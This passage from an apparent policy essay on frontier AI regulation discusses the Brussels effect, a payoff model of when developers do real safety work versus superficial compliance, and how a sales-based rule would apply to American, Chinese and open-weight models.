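Supporters of strict rules reply that foreign companies will comply too if the market is big enough. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on products sold worldwide. A company follows the strictest rule everywhere when it needs the market and making two versions would be expensive. Governments may also copy one another's rules. ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport, considers how vehicle emission standards in one market lead others to adopt similar ones later.

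On the payoff model's figures, the rule leads to real safety work only if the market that adopts it is worth more than 30 out of worldwide sales of 100. This assumes that the assessor is discerning and that the developer can sell elsewhere without permission. If the regulated market is worth 40, sales elsewhere bring in 60. Real safety work costs 20 and adds an 80 per cent chance of earning the other 40, for an expected total of 72. Presentation work gives 67, and withholding the model gives 60. If the regulated market is worth only 20, real safety work gives 76, but the developer can expect 82 by applying with no extra work and selling only elsewhere if refused, as is likely.

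The effect should be strongest for decisions made during training. A developer can easily switch off one feature for Europeans, but training a second frontier model for them would be very expensive. If regulators in a large market demanded evidence about how a developer had trained its model, customers elsewhere would get the safer model too. The developer could still keep the model out of that market, as Meta did with its multimodal models.

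A rule that applied to sales would also treat American and Chinese developers alike in the market it covered, which partly answers the complaint that only Americans would have to stop. Moonshot would need an accepted safety case to sell to American businesses, just as OpenAI would. The rule would be much less effective against a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download free, because there might be no sale to block. The regulator would have to act against the cloud companies that host such a model or the businesses that use it, and it could do nothing about a model that a foreign government built for its own use.
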